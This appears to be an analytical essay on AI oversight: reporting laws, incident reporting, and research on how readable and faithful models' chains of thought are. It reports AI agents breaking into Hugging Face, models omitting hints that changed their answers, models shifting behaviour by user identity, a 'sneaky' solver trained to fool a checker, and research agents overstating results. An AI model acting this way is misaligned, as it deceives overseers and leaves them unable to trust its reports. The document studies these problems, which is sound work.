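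Companies can disclose very little when no law requires it. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result that readers could match to the model, and only nine had one by launch day. The companies may have run tests privately, and because the count goes back to 2021, it includes many models that nobody would have thought dangerous. American companies published system cards before any law required them, but voluntary practices may not last. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports on a review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

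The laws also make it riskier to mislead. A Californian developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, although honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt. A false sentence in a system card, which might previously have caused a company some embarrassment, can now bring a penalty of up to $1 million. Employees who assess such risks can report a violation to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate against them. The possibility of such a report may well be a stronger deterrent than the penalty, since $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

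Reports can provide this benefit even if some go unread, but they must make definite claims, because nobody can prove a vague statement false. The most valuable lines in a framework or system card are therefore those that an insider or an evaluator could check.

### A break-in below the reporting threshold

A law can also require too little reporting. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara.

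The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Three of the four kinds require that someone has died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has actually caused harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An AI system that breaks into another company and hurts nobody can fall outside all four. California did not require OpenAI to report this break-in, though it would have fined the company for leaving the supported languages out of a release report.

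OpenAI did notify the European authorities. The European rules cover a wider range of harm, but they do not require an outside investigation or make the developer share what it learned with competitors. The public has learned of recent incidents of this kind from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents broke into, and the developers' own announcements.

Kara recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Outsiders would investigate the serious ones, and developers would have to preserve the relevant data, plan repairs and show that they had made them. The extra paperwork might be small. If a developer had 50 near misses a year and each report took 20 hours, the total would be 1,000 hours, about half of one person's working year. Fully investigating all 50 at 200 hours each would take 10,000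 hours, the work of five or six people for a year, so it would make sense to reserve full investigations for the incidents people could learn the most from.

Someone at the company would still have to decide whether an odd event counted as a near miss, knowing that a yes would bring in the regulator. Kara suggests trying safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. The protection could not excuse everything a report revealed, or a company could avoid penalties for carelessness simply by reporting it.

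## Asking AI models to show their reasoning

Reporting laws make companies account for their models. Developers and users can also ask a model to explain its own answers, in which case the model is the one being overseen. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and everything it has written so far feeds into the next one. It can therefore write out intermediate steps and use them much as a person uses rough working on paper. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and developers now train many models to write a long one before answering.

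An overseer may want a model's reasoning to be readable, so that someone can follow it and spot a mistake, or faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. If a student copies a neighbour's answer and then adds a neat, correct proof, the proof is readable but unfaithful, while another student's crossed-out scrawl may be faithful but impossible to follow. The neat proof is enough for a teacher who only wants to know whether the answer is right, but it doesn't show whether the student could solve the next problem alone.

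*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a philosophy paper, compares a model's chain of thought to a person's thinking aloud, which often gives some insight into how the person reasons. But it warns that chains of thought are often unfaithful and seem to include false claims about why the model gave its answer.

### Training a model to be easy to check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on readability at OpenAI. The researchers first rewarded a model only for getting grade-school maths problems right. It became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and eventually even its correct solutions were largely unintelligible. Human contractors, given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct, made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions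 as on those from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

The researchers then trained the solver against a checker, a smaller model built with about a thousandth of the computing power. In each round, they first trained the checker to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the solver by rewarding it for convincing the checker, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" role. The wrong solutions went into the checker's next round of training, so a trick that had fooled it once was less likely to work again.

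Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end they did about as well as they had with the original model, although the solver now got many more problems right. However, the solver's accuracy rose only half as much as that of the model trained for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the solver's accuracy at 60 per cent and the other model's at 80 per cent.

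This is cleaner evidence than most of the human cases that a demand for proof can detract from the goal, because both models started from the same point and worked on the same kind of problem. But it covers only one set of easy problems with known answers. The researchers also think they may have overstated the tax, because they made the model use the same text to solve the problem and to convince the checker.

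In another version, they rewarded the solver only for convincing the checker, whether or not the answer was right. They stopped each round once accuracy had fallen below 20 per cent, and found no significant improvement in how well people could judge the solutions. Larger checkers were harder to fool. In the main experiment, a very small checker produced weak solvers, while one as large as the solver didn't become more robust and left the solutions hard to read.

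### Leaving the proof to a second model

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The solver works out the problem by any method, and the translator rewrites the solution so that a smaller model can check it. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the solver with a translator 56.9 per cent. A single model trained to be both correct and checkable was right only 22.3 per cent of the time. Kim and Lee suggest that this model may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

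The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Kim and Lee call this faithfulness, but an overseer usually also wants the translation to follow the solver's reasoning, and it may reach the same answer by a different route. The solver was wrong on 43 per cent of the problems, and the translator usually had to write up those wrong answers. Its training discouraged it from making wrong answers convincing, which was possible only because the researchers knew the right ones. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

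### When the reasoning leaves out a hint

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' stated reasoning was faithful by asking the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is A. If a model changed its answer to A, the hint had probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention the hint, but often the reasoning didn't. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) used one of these hints on two fairly small models. The models cited the hint in 45 to 76 per cent of the cases where their answer changed, depending on the model and the set of questions.

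*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 12 models with publicly available weights. Young collected 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. In 11.8 per cent of them, the model mentioned the hint in neither its reasoning nor its answer. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of all cases. This matters most for hints that Young classes as unethical, which models mentioned in the reasoning but left out of the answer 62.7 per cent of the time.

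These rates depend heavily on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that one automated judge rated 69.7 per cent of cases as faithful, while another method gave 82.6 per cent. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the two differed by 43 percentage points. A model may mention "the suggested answer" without making clear that the suggestion changed its answer, and judges can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as faithful.

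The hint test also works only for influences that researchers plant. If a model gives a different answer because of something in the prompt that nobody thought to vary, the test will miss it.

### What better reasoning costs

Sivakumaran and colleagues also tried to train models to reason more faithfully. They cut off a model's reasoning partway through, asked other models to finish it, and rewarded the first model when the others reached the same answer. They did this on the theory that reasoning others can follow is more likely to be the real basis for the answer. The table shows average results for the model Qwen3-14B on four sets of reasoning problems. The last two columns show how much the answer suffers when researchers cut the reasoning short or insert mistakes into it. A higher score suggests that the model relies on what it writes.

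| What the training rewarded | Correct answers | Cites a hint that changed its answer | Reliance, reasoning cut short | Reliance, mistakes inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Correct answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Reasoning others can follow | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Both at once | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reasoning first, then correct answers | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |
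| Citing hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Training this model only for clear reasoning lowered its accuracy by about three percentage points. Training it first for clear reasoning and then for correct answers made it more accurate than before, but a point less accurate than the version trained only for correct answers. This suggests a much smaller loss of accuracy than the 20 points in the OpenAI experiment, though the problems and the measures of clarity were different.

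The last row is a case of inflated evidence. Rewarding the model for citing hints raised its score for doing so by more than 12 points, but accuracy and both other measures of faithfulness fell. Similarly, a state's pupils may improve on its own test but not on an audit test. A developer who had measured only hint citation would have concluded that this model was the most faithful of the six.

Making a model's reasoning easier to monitor can also take more computing power, because the model may have to generate more tokens. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), Guan and colleagues (2025) found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. But DiffusionGemma, which generates text in whole blocks, produced less reasoning than the ordinary Gemma model on every test and was about equally easy to monitor. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*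 (2026) cites research showing that wordy reasoning makes weaker models worse at oversight and tires human readers.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that ordinary training on problems with checkable answers can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor without any special effort. It scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless ones it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Kirchner and colleagues found that such training made solutions harder to read, but they and the 2026 paper could both be right, because a monitor can notice signs of cheating in a rambling chain of thought that a person couldn't check for correctness in 45 seconds.

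### Models that recognise the person asking

A model's behaviour can be influenced even when nobody has planted a hint. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes the user's email address in the text that the model reads. *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues for the research organisation Transluce, varied that address and a short note about the user while keeping the tasks the same. The study used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented staff at the same organisations, celebrities, and ordinary Americans.

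With the well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale. The invented staff produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so working at an AI company explains only part of the effect.

The shifts were much larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own actions fell by 5 points. But it was less cautious with Askell's borderline requests, treating them as suspicious 7.3 percentage points less often than an ordinary user's and giving substantive help 8.1 points more often.

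An automated judge found that the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84 per cent) and a suspicion that the exchange was a test in only 1.5 per cent. Only summaries of the reasoning were available, so the full text may have mentioned identity more often. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Some older models often mentioned who the user was, including Claude Opus 4.5 in 30 per cent of cases. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3 per cent of cases, but their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash, by contrast, mentioned the user's identity in 63 per cent.

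The workers in Bernstein's phone factory also changed their behaviour when a supervisor was near, but they could explain why. Nothing in the Transluce results shows that the models were hiding a motive. The change in confidence persisted when the researchers switched off written reasoning, so at least part of it doesn't depend on anything the model writes down, and reading the chain of thought more closely would not reveal that part. The researchers found the change by comparing the model's behaviour with different users. Developers who test only with invented names could miss it, although an average shift of one or two points would rarely matter by itself.

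### Research agents that overstate their results

An AI agent usually ends a long project by writing a report. Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a way of training AI models that worked as well as a method human researchers had recently published, which the agents had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, even though the agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. Owen and Bye answer their title's question with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", because the agents' write-ups overstated their results.

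Epoch could catch the exaggeration because it had measured the gains separately from the write-ups. A manager with only the agent's report might have built further work on a technique that barely helped. The agents inflated their evidence, but the test doesn't show that writing the reports detracted from the research. They might have done no better if nobody had asked for a report. The test also covers only one human invention, so it can't establish how often agents exaggerate in other kinds of work.

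### How far the comparison with paperwork holds

A chain of thought can be by-product evidence. On a hard problem, the model needs the intermediate steps to reach the answer, and an overseer can read them without requiring extra work from the model. Sivakumaran and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Qwen3-14B's scores for reliance on the full reasoning were 0.52 and 0.58 on the two sets of problems where it got only about a third of the answers right, and 0.33 and 0.28 on the two easier sets. The pattern is only suggestive, because the scores from inserting mistakes did not follow it.

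When a model explains its answer after reaching it, it writes the explanation for others to inspect. Kim and Lee's translations and the agents' research reports are both examples. A false statement in such an explanation doesn't affect the result it describes, so the model can do the task without explaining it accurately. The reasoning a model writes before answering an easy question can be similar, because the model may have effectively settled on its answer before writing anything.

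The length of a model's output is the closest equivalent to a worker's hours. If an operator allows 10,000 tokens for a task, every token the model uses only to make its reasoning clear to a reader is one it can't use to solve the problem. Social workers filling in a ten-page form faced the same trade-off. But unlike a social worker, who can't add hours to the day, an operator can pay for more tokens or have a second model write the explanation. On a hard problem, some of the tokens that make the reasoning clear to a reader also help the model solve it.

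Goals can compete in training as duties compete for a worker's attention. When Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded clear reasoning and correct answers together, progress on correct answers stalled, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts for competing duties. They got better results by training for one and then the other, which has no obvious equivalent in a school or an office. The burden of training also falls mostly on the developer, who trains the model once for all its later uses, while a claimant who files a monthly report has to repeat the work every month.

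The overseer still has limited time to read. Checking 10,000 maths solutions at 45 seconds each would take 125 hours. Because models can produce text far faster than people can read it, the time saved by making solutions readable is mostly the overseer's. A compliance form also saves the overseer time, but usually by taking up the worker's.

A social worker who records a visit to a child that never took place normally knows that the entry is false. But a model may have no reliable way to describe what produced its answer, so telling it to be honest may not make its account faithful.

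### Whether readable reasoning is worth its price

Supporters of readable reasoning can argue that a somewhat less accurate model is sometimes more useful. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model trained only for accuracy gets 80 of 100 problems right, and hurried reviewers catch 10 of its 20 mistakes. A more readable model gets only 60 right, but reviewers catch 36 of its 40 mistakes. If reviewers never reject a correct answer, the readable model provides 20 fewer correct answers but lets through 4 mistakes instead of 10. The readable model is better when each mistake that gets through does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That could easily be true of drug doses, but is unlikely for restaurant recommendations. The case is much easier to make if readability lowers accuracy by closer to one point than 20.

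Overseers can also read a model's reasoning to detect behaviour that its answer conceals. OpenAI has committed to reporting in future system cards how easy its models' reasoning is to monitor, for as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. The company also tries to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought. Training a model to produce reasoning that looks acceptable can teach it to leave out whatever the overseer would object to.

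The opposing view is that a clear explanation makes people trust an answer more than they should. In the OpenAI experiment, the sneaky solver's mistakes became subtler with each round, and contractors got worse at spotting them. Kirchner and colleagues warn, however, that this result comes from a pilot with design flaws. An overseer who has read a fluent, orderly argument may also feel less need to check the result independently. The Nimrod team's assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had a similar effect.

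Overseers have more reason for caution when they want to know why a model acted than when they want to know whether its answer is right. A reader can check a readable proof line by line, whatever its source. But if the question is whether the model would behave the same way with another user, a chain of thought that mentions the user's identity is a useful warning, while one that doesn't is only weak evidence that identity had no effect. Reading more transcripts helps only if the omissions are scattered among them. If a model left out an influence at random 11.8 per cent of the time, five transcripts would almost certainly reveal it. In the Transluce study, however, the researchers inspected 186 combinations of user and task, with 100 transcripts for each, and in 60 of those combinations no transcript mentioned the user or a test.
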